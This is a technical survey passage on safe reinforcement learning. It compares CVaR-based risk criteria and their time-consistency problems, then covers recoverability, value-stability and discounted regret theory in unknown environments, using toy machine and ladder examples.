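This is a strong case against applying CVaR again at every decision, but a weaker one against CVaR of the whole return. The worst half of the runs with a worn bearing is the worst quarter of all runs. An owner who applies p = 0.5 a second time therefore tightens her criterion from the worst half to the worst quarter without deciding to. To keep her original criterion, she has to change the level. Once she knows the bearing is worn, every remaining possibility belongs to the half of runs she set out to improve, so she should weigh them all by their probabilities. That means using p = 1, which is expected value, and bold running is then better, at 4 against 3. Gagne and Dayan call this the precommitted approach. In their example, the level rises from 0.1 to 1 at the second choice.

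So the agent can be consistent by keeping its plan, but one odd feature of the plan is that it depends on things that could have happened and didn't. Let q be the share of machines with worn bearings. When q is at least one half, the bold plan has a CVaR of 8(1 − q) and the careful plan a CVaR of 3, so the owner should plan to run boldly if q is below 0.625 and carefully if it is above. Two owners whose worn machines have identical prospects may therefore have to act differently because their factories had different defect rates. This is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that only the future should matter to a decision.

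The plan also becomes more cautious after good luck and less cautious after bad luck. Gagne and Dayan simulated agents that cross a grid beside a lava pit. The precommitted agent took a riskier route at first, and after surviving it kept further from the pit, because good luck lowers the level that it has to use later. In the worn bearing example, bad news raises the level, and the owner becomes indifferent to risk just when things have started to go wrong. The criterion requires this of someone who cares about the distribution of whole runs, but anyone who chose a tail criterion to be careful in dangerous situations has a reason to look for another one.

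### Carrying a target through time

Keeping the plan requires some memory of the past. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) describes Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott's 2011 result that remembering one number is enough.

It builds on Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which starts from a target c and subtracts a penalty for any shortfall in the owner's earnings. Once c is fixed, she only has to minimise the expected shortfall. This is an ordinary expected value, and all she needs to know about her past earnings is how much of the target remains. If she adds this amount to the state, dynamic programming works again.

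Suppose the bearing is worn and she has 8 to go. Careful running leaves a shortfall of 5, and bold running leaves 8 or 0, which is 4 on average, so she runs boldly. With only 3 to go, careful running is certain to close the gap, while bold running leaves 1.5 on average, so she runs carefully. She runs boldly only when she has more than 6 to go. Any starting target from 8 to 10 gives a net credit of 4, the highest possible, which equals the CVaR of the bold plan.

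With discounting, the owner restates the remaining target each day in the next day's terms, so a target of c becomes (c − r)/γ after a reward of r. If a machine earns 5 a day and γ = 0.9, a target of 50 stays at 50. A target of 60 rises to 61.1 the next day and keeps growing without limit, because careful running can never reach it.

Bäuerle and Ott's method gives the right answer but is awkward to use. Xia and Glynn (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion*, object that the target can be any real number and each target poses a different problem. Muni and colleagues add that algorithms that learn by trial and error get no feedback along the way, because every step in the enlarged problem has a reward of zero and only the final shortfall counts. The difficulty is worse over an infinite horizon, where the true values grow without limit as the target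 rises. Most algorithms search among bounded functions, and the only bounded solution to the method's equation is zero everywhere, which doesn't help in choosing an action.

Muni and colleagues solve this by spreading the final result over the steps. Each step earns a credit equal to the amount by which its reward reduces the outstanding shortfall:

credit = c⁺ − (c − r)⁺,

where c⁺ is c if c is positive and zero otherwise. An owner with 12 to go who earns 10 gets a credit of 10. If she earns another 10, she gets a credit of 2, because only 2 were still missing, and further earnings bring no credit at all. The credits add up to the starting shortfall minus the final one, so the best policy stays the same.

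They prove that the usual step-by-step updates now converge to the correct values from any bounded starting guess, and that the algorithm can cap the target at the largest possible return without affecting the result. For a machine that earns at most 10 a day at γ = 0.9, that cap is 100. The algorithm can then divide the range of targets into a grid, with an error that shrinks as the grid gets finer. One calculation gives the best policy for every starting target, and hence for every level p.

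### The decomposition that failed

The level p always lies between 0 and 1, so it seems easier to track than a target that can take any value. Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2015, and many later algorithms relied on it.

The idea comes from viewing CVaR as an adversary who may multiply the probability of any run by up to 1/p. If the adversary multiplies the probability of the first event by k, a factor of 1/(pk) is left for everything that follows, so the level after that event is pk. In the worn-bearing example, the adversary doubles the probability of wear from 0.5 to 1. This uses up the whole allowance, so the level rises from 0.5 to 1. For a policy fixed in advance, updating the level this way gives the exact CVaR. Chow and colleagues also let the agent pick the best action for each combination of state and level.

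Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) prove in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this further step is invalid. In their counterexample, p is 0.5 and the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. The second state pays 10. In the first, a safe action pays 0, and a gamble pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The safe policy returns 0 or 10, so its CVaR is 0. Under the gambling policy, the worst half of runs contains the losses of 50, which have probability 0.2, and enough runs paying 10 to supply the other 0.3, so its CVaR is −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

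The decomposition gets the order of moves wrong. In the correct calculation, the agent commits to a policy and the adversary then picks the worst reweighting of the starting states. The decomposition lets the agent choose its action after seeing the reweighting. If the adversary puts all the weight on the first state, the level there is 1 and the agent takes the gamble, which has a mean of 40. If the adversary gives that state a weight of 0.4, the agent plays safe and gets 6. The adversary does best with a weight of 0.6, which yields 4. But no real policy can respond to the reweighting, because it exists only in the calculation. Moving second can only help the agent, so the calculated value is never too low and sometimes too high, which is the more dangerous error for a safety measure. A finer grid of levels doesn't remove the error.

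For the worn bearing, the decomposition happens to give the correct 4. Hau and colleagues suspect that others missed the mistake because the method does work for evaluating a given policy. They list several published algorithms whose optimality claims no longer hold, including the one that Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes proposed for problems like the taxi in unknown traffic. The counterexample doesn't affect Rigter and colleagues' result that CVaR covers both chance and ignorance, because that result concerns what the measure captures. Hau and colleagues also show that a similar decomposition is valid for VaR. The VaR formula uses the best division of the level among the branches, whereas the CVaR formula uses the worst. For VaR, choosing the division and choosing the policy are therefore both maximisations, so their order doesn't matter.

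Godbout and Durand found that the failure begins before any optimisation. When a policy's actions depend on the tracked level, the decomposition can overstate that policy's CVaR, because different parts of the calculation assign incompatible levels to the same history. They also construct an MDP in which no single level-tracking policy is best for all starting levels, so no algorithm can find one. They advise training a separate policy for each level of interest. The running target avoids this limit because each outstanding amount defines an ordinary expected-value problem, and one policy can solve all of these problems at once.

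### Applying the measure at every step

A different response is to give up on the distribution of the whole return and build time consistency into the criterion. A nested criterion applies a risk measure ρ to the last step, adds the result to the reward of the step before, applies ρ again, and continues back to the start:

ρ( r₀ + ρ( r₁ + ρ( r₂ + … ) ) ).

With CVaR at 0.5 as ρ, the owner rates bold running on a worn bearing at 0 and careful running at 3, so she plans to run carefully from the beginning and never has a reason to change her plan. Dynamic programming works, and she needs to know only the current state and the time left.

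Suppose a criterion rates the remaining rewards at every date, rates a future of zeros at zero, never falls when rewards rise, and counts today's known reward in full. If it is also time-consistent, it must have the nested form. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) restates this result from an earlier theorem by Ruszczyński.

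The drawback is that the result no longer describes the worst fraction p of runs. Suppose two steps each give a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability. The total is 0 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/2 and 4 with probability 1/4, so the static CVaR at 0.5, the average over the worst half of runs, is 1. The nested CVaR is 0 because it values each step, starting with the last, by its worse half, where the reward is 0. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives a similar example with costs, where the static measure is 3 and the nested one is 4. Rigter warns that nested measures compound the risk of poor outcomes at each step and can be much more conservative than static ones. Over ten steps with rewards of 0 or 2, the static CVaR is about 7.5, while the nested CVaR is still 0, a total that occurs in only one run in 1,024 on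 average.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives formulas that explain the gap. Under static CVaR, the adversary can raise the probabilities of successive events by factors whose product over the whole run is at most 1/p. Under nested CVaR, it can raise them by a factor of up to 1/p at every step. Nested CVaR may be the right model for an owner who distrusts each day's probabilities separately, but it is the wrong one for an owner who wants to improve the worst tenth of her runs.

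The compounding can make a favourable activity look unfavourable. Gagne and Dayan consider steps that each yield 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. Adding steps raises the static CVaR, because a long series rarely ends in a loss. But at p = 0.1 the nested CVaR of every step is −1, so each extra step lowers the score by 1. Whether a month's work looks worth doing can then depend on whether it is described as one step or thirty. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, they construct a problem in which the nested criterion ranks a certain loss of 4 above an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

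The nested measure can also be less cautious than static CVaR. Suppose a machine pays 100 if it survives two days and has a 5 percent chance of breaking permanently on each day. At p = 0.1, the nested measure counts each 5 percent chance as 50 percent, which gives the machine a value of 25. The machine breaks within the two days in 9.75 percent of runs, so the worst tenth of runs are almost all failures and the static CVaR is only 2.5, a tenth of the nested value.

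Both mismatches arise because nested CVaR is not law-invariant. Coache and Jaimungal call a measure law-invariant if it gives the same score to any two returns with the same distribution. If the owner learned in one step whether the machine would survive both days, the nested score would be 2.5. It rises to 25 only because the owner learns this in two steps. With the payments of 0 or 2, learning the outcome in two steps lowers the score from 1 to 0.

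Grand-Clément reports a theorem on how far this problem extends. Under fairly general assumptions, the only nested measures that depend solely on the distribution of the return are the entropic risk measures,

ERM_λ(X) = −(1/λ) · log E[exp(−λX)],

together with their two limits, expected value as λ goes to 0 and the worst case as λ goes to infinity. Among coherent measures, only the two limits qualify.

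The entropic measure gives the same result when nested because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. With λ = 1, a step that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability scores 0.57, and two independent steps score 1.13 whether they are evaluated together or in sequence. The measure isn't coherent because it doesn't scale with the stakes. Doubling the single step's payoffs to 0 or 4 raises its score only to 0.67. The theorem therefore implies that if the owner wants a coherent criterion strictly between the mean and the worst case, she has to give up either time consistency or the link to the distribution of her return.

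Some algorithms give up both by accident. A popular approach learns the whole distribution of returns for each action and, at each step, picks the action with the best CVaR at a fixed level. Muni and colleagues cite a result by Lim and Malik that the resulting policy is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR.

Nobody yet knows which of these rules, if any, people follow. Gagne and Dayan fitted a CVaR model to the choices of 792 people in a standard two-stage task. The model described about 40 percent of them better than an expected-value model did, and many of these people behaved as if p were below 0.2. But the task is too simple to distinguish the precommitted, nested and re-applied versions, and Gagne and Dayan designed several other problems, including the lava grid, to tell them apart.

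### The worst days in the long run

All the criteria so far apply to what a run earns from some date onwards. The owner of a machine that runs for years may care more about how bad its worst days are. Xia and Glynn give the example of an investor who can't bear large losses on the way, even if the final result hardly varies, and they appear to have been the first to study the matching criterion for MDPs. They take the CVaR of each day's reward and average these values over an ever longer period. They assume that the starting state eventually stops affecting the process, whatever the policy, so the long-run average equals the CVaR of one day's reward in the steady state.

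This criterion is fairly easy to optimise. Dynamic programming doesn't apply directly, because the edge of the tail depends on the whole policy. But that edge must be one of the rewards that can occur on a single day. For a machine that can earn 0, 5 or 10, it is therefore enough to try three values for the edge, each of which gives an ordinary long-run average problem. At least one of the best policies depends only on the current state and uses no randomisation. For larger problems Xia and Glynn offer a faster method, but it may stop at a policy that is only locally best, meaning better than similar policies. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to a learner that doesn't know the odds and has only a single run to learn from. They prove that the learner settles on a locally best policy if it comes close enough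 to one late enough in its training.

Wang and colleagues state that the criterion can't distinguish isolated bad periods from clusters of them. Suppose one machine fails on a random tenth of days and is ready again the next morning, while another runs for about 900 days and then is broken for about 100. Each earns 10 on a working day. Income on a randomly chosen day has the same distribution for both, so both have a single-day CVaR of 5 at p = 0.2. But over the worst fifth of 30-day periods, the first machine earns an average of about 246 and the second about 150. An owner with savings for one bad week could get by with the first machine but be ruined by the second.

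The permanent machine falls outside Xia and Glynn's assumption because its first morning affects every later day, but one can still apply their formula to it. After a bold start, the machine has a one-in-ten chance of being broken on any given day, so its single-day CVaR at p = 0.2 is 5, the same as for the machine that fails on scattered days. Yet every owner of the machine with scattered failures averages 9 a day in the long run, while one in ten owners of the permanent machine earns nothing from the first day on.

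## Environments that forgive mistakes: recoverability and value-stability

The single-day CVaR doesn't distinguish scattered failures from a permanent one. That difference matters most to someone still learning how a machine works.

Suppose a repairable machine may be a dud. A sound machine should be run boldly and a dud carefully, so whatever the operator does first would be a mistake on one of them. A rule against all mistakes would therefore prevent learning. Tail criteria don't solve this, because calculating the tail across both kinds of machine requires a probability for each, and the operator may have no basis for assigning one. The second view of safety is that early mistakes are acceptable, and the task is to identify environments where an agent can recover from them.

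If every environment on a list leaves room to recover from mistakes, a single policy can reach the best long-run average in each of them with probability 1, without knowing which one it faces. Its long-run average then has no bad tail in any of these environments, at any level p, and this holds for any prior probabilities over them.

A learner doesn't need room for mistakes if its mistakes leave the environment unchanged, as when a forecaster is wrong about rain. Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, note that Solomonoff induction, a general method of prediction, succeeds for any countable class of probability laws, meaning any class whose members can be listed. No method can do the same once the environment reacts to the learner's actions. Kosoy's class contains only two environments, but no learner can succeed in both, because one wrong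 action loses everything. Hutter used a pair of this kind in a 2000 report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

### Hutter's mixture policy

In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter asked when a single policy can do well in every environment of a class. A policy is *self-optimizing* for a class if its average reward in each environment approaches the best average attainable there. Hutter's candidate is a Bayesian policy that maximises expected total reward under a weighted mixture of the environments, where every weight is positive and the weights sum to 1.

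Hutter proves that if any self-optimizing policy exists for a class, the mixture policy is self-optimizing too. The argument is short. The mixture policy maximises the weighted average of the values across the class, so it also minimises the weighted average of the losses. Suppose some rival policy loses at most 0.001 a day in every environment. The mixture policy's weighted average loss is then at most 0.001 as well. At worst, all of this loss falls in the true environment, and if that environment has a weight of 1/100, the loss there is at most 0.1 a day. Over longer lifespans the rival's daily loss shrinks to zero, and so does a hundred times that loss. (In this version the learner fixes its lifespan in advance and has a separate policy for each lifespan.)

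The theorem assumes that the class has a self-optimizing policy, so all the difficulty lies in determining which classes have one. Hutter shows that the class of ergodic MDPs does. "Ergodic" has several meanings in this literature, and Hutter uses a weak one, which requires only that some policy visits every state infinitely often. For finite MDPs, this is equivalent to being *communicating*.

The proof uses a crude learner. With a lifespan of m days, it acts at random for about m^(2/3) days, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the policy that is best under those estimates. For a lifespan of a million days, it acts at random for 10,000 days, or 1 percent of the time. The random phase takes up a fraction m^(−1/3) of the lifespan, and errors in the estimates cause a further loss of about the same size, so both losses approach zero as m grows.

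Ergodicity is hard to check when the learner doesn't observe the state, or when the environment depends on its whole past. In *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2006) therefore proposed value-stability, a condition on rewards alone. Their 2008 paper added recoverability as a separate, weaker condition and gave a version of the theory for environments with traps.

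### Person A and person B

The environments in these papers may respond to the whole history of actions, observations and rewards. All the definitions concern the average reward over the first m steps as m grows, and this average may not converge. For example, suppose a machine earns 10 a day while working and nothing while idle, and it alternates between the two, with each spell twice as long as the one before. Its average reward keeps swinging between about 3.3, the *lower limit*, and about 6.7, the *upper limit*.

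An environment is *explorable* if there is a number V* such that some policy's average converges to V* with probability 1, and every policy's average has an upper limit of at most V* with probability 1. It is *upper explorable* if the best policy's average must have V* as its upper limit but need not converge to it.

Ryabko and Hutter call an upper explorable environment *recoverable* if, after every finite history h that can occur, there is a policy p with

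P( upper limit of the average under p = V* | h ) = 1.

Recoverability means that no finite sequence of actions puts the best upper limit out of reach. The policy p may use full knowledge of the environment, so a learner without that knowledge still has to find the way back.

Value-stability adds a condition on speed, which Ryabko and Hutter explain with two people. Person A has taken k steps, possibly all of them bad, and then realises what the environment is and how to act in it. Person B has acted optimally from the beginning. Let B_n be the reward that B expects over the next n steps and A_n the reward that A actually gets over the same steps. An explorable environment is *value-stable* if, after every history h of k steps, A has a policy for which

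P( B_n − A_n > d(k, ε) + nε | h ) ≤ φ(n, ε),

where d(k, ε)/k goes to zero as k grows, and the sum of φ(n, ε) over all n is finite, for every ε above zero. B's expected rewards must also average out to V*.

The term d(k, ε) is the reward A may lose while recovering from k bad steps. It may grow with k, but more slowly than k itself, written d = o(k). If it grows like the square root of k, for example, recovering from 100 bad steps loses 10 units of reward, and recovering from 10,000 loses 100. The term nε allows for ordinary random fluctuations in A's rewards. Because the φ's have a finite sum, with probability 1 A falls behind by more than these two terms combined only finitely often. The same functions d and φ must apply to every history, so no history can make these fluctuations take exceptionally long to even out.

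The comparison begins after step k, so it leaves out whatever A lost during the k bad steps, which the long-run average ignores anyway.

The repairable machine easily meets the condition for value-stability. B earns 10 a day. At worst, A loses 10 by spending a day going back to the start, plus about 2.2 on average from occasional failed starts. A therefore loses about 12.2 in recovering, whether it has been wrong for a week or a century. Each further failed start loses another 20 and is a tenth as likely as the last, so φ falls exponentially. Ryabko and Hutter prove that every finite ergodic MDP is value-stable for essentially this reason.

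### Testing a more hopeful hypothesis

Their main theorem is that any countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimizing policy. They prove it by constructing such a policy, and the construction shows why the speed of recovery matters. The learner goes through the list of environments as follows.

1. It adopts the first environment that is still credible as a working hypothesis, and follows the best policy for it until the average reward is close to the predicted value.
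2. It picks an environment whose best average is higher, and follows the best policy for that one instead.
3. It ends this test when the rewards fall too far behind the prediction, when the history has become too improbable under the optimistic hypothesis, or when the total number of steps has tripled since the test began.
4. If both hypotheses are still credible, it returns to the working hypothesis for a longer spell and then repeats the test with a narrower margin.

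The learner tests only optimistic alternatives because a pessimistic error can go unnoticed. Someone who expects 10 a day from a dud soon discovers the mistake. But someone who wrongly believes that a machine is a dud runs it carefully and earns exactly the 5 a day they expected. They could go on like this forever, since only a bold start can correct the mistake.

When outcomes are uncertain, the learner decides whether a hypothesis is still credible by dividing the probability of the history under that hypothesis by its probability under a mixture of all the hypotheses. Suppose the repairable machine is either a dud that always breaks or an ordinary one that breaks on one bold start in ten, and the mixture gives the two equal weight. After one failed start, the ratio is 0.1/0.55, or 0.18, for the ordinary machine and 1.82 for the dud. After three failures, the ratio for the ordinary machine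 is 0.002. A single success rules out the dud, because a dud has zero probability of producing one.

The learner drops a hypothesis whose ratio falls below a threshold. The threshold starts at one half, so one unlucky start is enough to reject an ordinary machine. The rejection isn't final, because every environment appears infinitely often on the list, and later tests last longer. The learner also halves the threshold whenever its working hypothesis fails. With probability 1, the ratio for the true environment stays above some positive number, so from some point on that environment always passes the test.

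Slow growth in d(k) matters at two points. If the learner has spent k steps acting on another hypothesis, its rewards may lag even if the optimistic one is true, so it must allow for a shortfall of d(k) before giving up on that hypothesis. If the test fails, the learner must then return to the reward level of the working hypothesis. Both losses are small compared with k, so the learner can make their effect on the average reward arbitrarily small by waiting long enough between tests.

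However, an operator with a dud who follows this method never stops trying bold starts, because no number of failures can completely rule out that the machine is ordinary. The attempts become less and less frequent, and they are harmless if the machine can be repaired.

If the environments are recoverable but not value-stable, a simpler procedure can still attain the best *upper limit* of the average reward. Ryabko and Hutter prove this for any countable class of recoverable environments. The learner works through the list of environments over and over, following the best policy for each one until the average reward is close to that environment's best value or the environment is no longer credible. It returns to the true environment infinitely often, and each time the average gets closer to the best possible value.

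That is a much weaker guarantee. An operator's average could come very close to 10 a day on infinitely many dates and still be very low on most of the dates in between. Few people would call the policy safe because of its best dates, so recoverability without speed gives little support to the view that recovery is what matters.

### A ladder, and a class that nobody can learn

Passive prediction is the easiest example of value-stability. A forecaster earns 1 for giving the right probabilities for the next observation and 0 otherwise. After any number of bad forecasts, a forecaster who learns the true law can forecast correctly from the next step on, so d is at most 1. Ryabko and Hutter also give a sufficient condition for value-stability in environments where early events gradually lose their influence on later rewards, and show that some MDPs with hidden states satisfy it.

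They then construct an environment with infinitely many states to show that the idea also applies beyond finite MDPs. The environment is a ladder with a slot machine on every rung. Each machine pays 1 with its own fixed probability and 0 otherwise. The player can pull the lever on the current rung, climb one rung, or go down, and moving earns nothing.

In one version of the ladder, moving down takes the player straight to the bottom. If higher rungs always give slightly more reward, the best policy must keep climbing forever, but it can climb slowly, staying below rung √t until step t. A player who has wasted k steps can catch up by dropping to the bottom in one move and climbing about √k rungs. The reward lost while recovering grows like √k, so the ladder is value-stable.

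In the other version, each downward move covers only one rung. Suppose the bottom machine always pays 1 and the others pay nothing. A player who has climbed n rungs needs n steps to return, and earns nothing during those steps while person B earns n. The player's long-run average still reaches 1 afterwards, so the environment is recoverable, but the reward lost during recovery is proportional to the length of the mistake.

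| Environment | Price of recovering from k bad steps | Value-stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Passive prediction | At most 1 | Yes |
| Repairable machine | About 12 on average, for any k | Yes |
| Ladder with a drop to the bottom | About √k | Yes |
| Ladder with one rung per step, only the bottom paying | k | No |

A player who knows the ladder can play optimally by staying at the bottom. Another of Ryabko and Hutter's constructions shows that slow recovery becomes a problem when the learner has to tell several environments apart.

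The learner has two actions, *a* and *b*, and *a* always gives a reward of 1. In environment 0, *b* always gives 0. In environment s, where s can be 1, 2, 3 and so on, *b* gives 0 until the learner has taken *a* at least s times and has also, at some point, taken *b* more times in a row than it has taken *a* in total. After that, *b* gives 2. The best long-run average reward is 1 in environment 0 and 2 in all the others. Every mistake can be repaired, with a loss of reward proportional to k.

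A learner that has taken *a* 1,000 times must take *b* more than 1,000 times in a row to find out whether *b* will yield a reward. If no reward comes, it has ruled out only environments 1 to 1,000, and its average reward has fallen below one half. It can go back to *a* until the average is near 1 again, but the next test must then be longer because it has taken *a* many more times. If it ever stops testing, it misses the reward of 2 a day in some environment, but if it never stops, its average in environment 0 repeatedly falls to one half or less. No policy is therefore self-optimizing for this class, so the requirement that d(k) grow more slowly than k cannot simply be relaxed to allow proportional growth. Ryabko and Hutter adapt the example to show that φ can't depend on the history either.

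The same class also illustrates the weaker theorem. The learner can space its tests far enough apart that its average in environment 0 repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 1, so it attains the best upper limit.

Removing environment 0 makes a self-optimizing policy possible. In each remaining environment, *b* eventually gives a reward, so the learner can keep testing *b* until it does and then stay with it. Recovery is still as slow as before. Value-stability is therefore sufficient for learning but not necessary. It is a property of a single environment, whereas whether learning is possible depends on which environments the learner has to tell apart. Ryabko and Hutter left open the question of a necessary and sufficient condition, and noted that nobody had found one even for passive environments.

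### Environments with traps

When some mistakes are permanent, Ryabko and Hutter replace V* with a lower target, W*. For each finite history, they take the best average reward that the learner can still attain with certainty, and W* is the lowest of these values. An environment is *worst-case value-stable* if it meets the same condition as before with W* in place of V*, so A only has to keep up with someone who earns W* on average. For any countable class of such environments, there is a single policy that, with probability 1, earns an average reward with a lower limit of at least W* in each environment.

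The definition usefully separates temporary losses from permanent ones, but the theorem guarantees only W*, the value left after the worst permanent mistake. Suppose a permanent machine is either sound or a dud. On a sound machine the worst permanent mistake is to start carefully, so W* is 5. On a dud it is to start boldly, so W* is 0. A careful start earns 5 on either machine, while a bold start earns 10 on a sound machine and 0 on a dud. Both meet the guarantee, so the owner cannot use the theorem to choose between them, which is her only decision. If the machine also had a self-destruct button, W* would be 0 in both cases, and pressing the button immediately would meet the guarantee.

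The original permanent machine, which breaks by chance on one bold start in ten, isn't explorable, so questions of recoverability and value-stability don't arise for it, even though the harm is plainly irreversible. A careful start gives an average of 5 with certainty, but a bold start has a 0.9 probability of beating it, so V* can't be 5. A bold start gives an average of either 10 or 0, so no single number is its value with probability 1. Ryabko and Hutter acknowledge that they consider only values attainable with certainty, and suggest expected value as one way to extend the theory. On the permanent machine, that would set the target at 9 and make a careful start the mistake, as under Kosoy's definition of a trap.

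Other authors allow traps but change what they compare the learner with. A policy is *asymptotically optimal* if its value approaches the best value still possible from its current situation. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that jumping into a trap doesn't count against the agent under this criterion. Regret measured from the states actually reached has the same loophole. Ryabko and Hutter instead compare the learner with what was possible at the start, so falling into a trap counts as failure.

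The meaning of "self-optimizing" has also shifted in this direction. Hutter also proved a discounted version of the mixture theorem, which measures value from the present onwards. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls the theorem a "source of great confusion" because Hutter's later book does not make clear whose actions produce the history. The mixture policy learns enough from a history that contains enough exploration, but when it chooses all the actions itself, it may settle on its current behaviour too early. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, therefore define a self-optimizing policy as one that acts optimally in the long run when it takes over from another policy. Their agent predicts its future rewards directly, without a model of the environment. It comes within any chosen margin of the best value still possible if it has chosen every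 action from the start, but it may fail if it takes over from another policy, because it learns what each action was worth under that policy.

Exploring enough to be asymptotically optimal everywhere is dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that approach the best remaining value in every computable environment. Such an agent can never rule out that another course of action has become better than its current one, so it has to keep trying everything. If each attempt carries a 1 percent chance of destruction, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 1 in 23,000, and with endless attempts it is zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent, provided the true environment offers no way to approach the maximum reward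 forever. The agent's own destruction is one such event, so the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated".

Like Plaut and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues object to theories that assume there are no traps. They explain that this simplification is worse than most because an algorithm designed for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in a world that has one, whereas an algorithm designed for bell-shaped noise often does only slightly worse when the noise has another shape. The criticism applies fully to Ryabko and Hutter's learner, whose endless tests are harmless only because the class of environments contains no lethal one. Their theorem does state this condition explicitly, and precisely enough to check in each case.

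### What the long-run average leaves out

Even in a forgiving environment, a harm counts only if it affects the reward. Suppose each breakdown of the repairable machine poisons the river behind the factory but does not affect the operator's pay. The machine is still value-stable, and the price of recovery is still about 12. Charging the operator for the poison doesn't fix this, because a single charge, however large, disappears from a long-run average. Under the theory, the harm counts as a failure to recover only if it lowers the reward on a lasting share of days.

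The restriction to countable classes is a less serious weakness. It does matter, because a class can consist entirely of value-stable environments and still be impossible to learn. One such class contains every fixed sequence of zeros and ones, with the learner earning 1 whenever it predicts the next digit correctly. For any policy, some sequence differs from its prediction at every step, so the policy earns nothing on that sequence. But the computable environments form a countable class, and so do the ergodic MDPs with rational transition probabilities, which can approximate any other ergodic MDP arbitrarily closely. Hutter adds that most of the 2002 results extend to continuous families under mild conditions. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) uses optimism to handle any finite or compact class, including some uncountable ones, though by the standard that compares an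 agent with what is still possible.

The requirement that the true environment be on the list matters more in practice. If the designer leaves out a kind of failure, the theorem doesn't protect against it, and neither does CVaR.

The most serious objection is that the main theorem sets no deadline by which the learner must do well. The operator of a repairable machine could spend the first thousand years breaking it and still have a perfect long-run average. Hutter's result for finite classes of ergodic MDPs does give a rate, but it is slow. The bound on average loss shrinks like m^(−1/3), where m is the lifespan, so reducing it by a factor of ten requires a lifespan a thousand times longer. The constant factor can also be enormous. In an MDP with ten states and two actions, where every possible transition has a probability of at least one half, Hutter's proof guarantees only a 1 in 262,144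 chance that nine random actions reach a given state. Anyone who needs good results soon must also consider the reward lost during recovery. Leike accounts for this loss by bounding regret under a discounted definition of recoverability.

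## Learning with discounting and bounded regret in recoverable environments

A discounted criterion, unlike a long-run average, counts the reward lost during recovery, so a slow recovery scores worse than a quick one. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses discounting in a second theory of recoverable environments. As in Ryabko and Hutter's theory, the agent faces an unknown environment from a countable list, and that environment may respond to the whole history, but here the result is a bound on regret.

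### The effective horizon

Rewards in this theory lie between 0 and 1, so a day's pay of 10 on the machine counts as 1. Each calendar day t has a weight γ_t, and the weights have a finite sum. Let Γ_t be the sum of the weights from day t onwards. The value of a policy on day t, given what has happened so far, is

V_t = E[ γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + … ] / Γ_t.

Dividing by Γ_t makes values from different dates comparable. A machine that pays the same amount every day has the same value on the first day as on the thousandth. Leike notes that this kind of discounting is time-consistent because the weight of a given calendar day doesn't change as that day approaches.

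The *effective horizon* H_t(ε) is the smallest number of days k for which Γ_{t+k}/Γ_t is at most ε. With ε = 0.01, the days within the horizon carry at least 99 percent of the remaining weight, and nothing that happens after them can change the value by more than 0.01.

With the usual discount factor of 0.9, the horizon is 44 days on every date. Other weights make it grow:

| Weight of day t | Horizon (ε = 0.01) on day 100 | Horizon on day 10,000 | Cost of two lost days on day 100 | Cost on day 10,000 |
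|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9^t | 44 days | 44 days | 19% | 19% |
| exp(−√t)/√t | About 113 days | About 942 days | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1/t² | About 9,900 days | About 990,000 days | 2.0% | 0.02% |

The last two columns show the share of value that an agent loses by earning nothing for two days, as the operator of the repairable machine does after a failed bold start. Under a constant factor of 0.9, the loss stays at 19 percent however old the machine is. Under the second rule, Γ_t is close to 2·exp(−√t). The loss is therefore about 1 − exp(√t − √(t + 2)), which shrinks towards zero as t grows.

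### Recoverability as a vanishing gap in value

Let V* be the best value attainable from the agent's current situation. An environment is recoverable in the sense of Leike and colleagues if

sup over π of | E[V* on day t after following the optimal policy] − E[V* on day t after following π] | → 0 as t grows.

In other words, if one agent follows the worst possible policy until time t and then acts optimally, and another acts optimally all along, the difference between their prospects at time t must approach zero as t increases.

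Whether the repairable machine is recoverable depends on the discount. With a constant factor of 0.9, an operator who finds it broken is about 12 percent behind one whose machine is already running boldly. This gap is the same on every date, so the machine is not recoverable. Under the discount exp(−√t)/√t, the gap falls from about 6 percent on day 100 to 0.6 percent on day 10,000, and the machine is recoverable. Leike and colleagues remark that a growing horizon makes every finite communicating MDP recoverable, whereas under a constant discount factor an environment is recoverable only if it allows ever faster recovery.

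Ryabko and Hutter use the same word for a different property. Their definition requires only that the best long-run average reward remain attainable, however long that takes. The ladder, where the player moves one rung at a time and gets reward only at the bottom, meets this definition. But a player who has climbed for 100 days needs another 100 to get back, and under the discount function exp(−√t)/√t, the days spent returning carry about 98 percent of the remaining weight. The gap in optimal value approaches 1 as the climb gets longer, so the ladder fails the 2016 condition.

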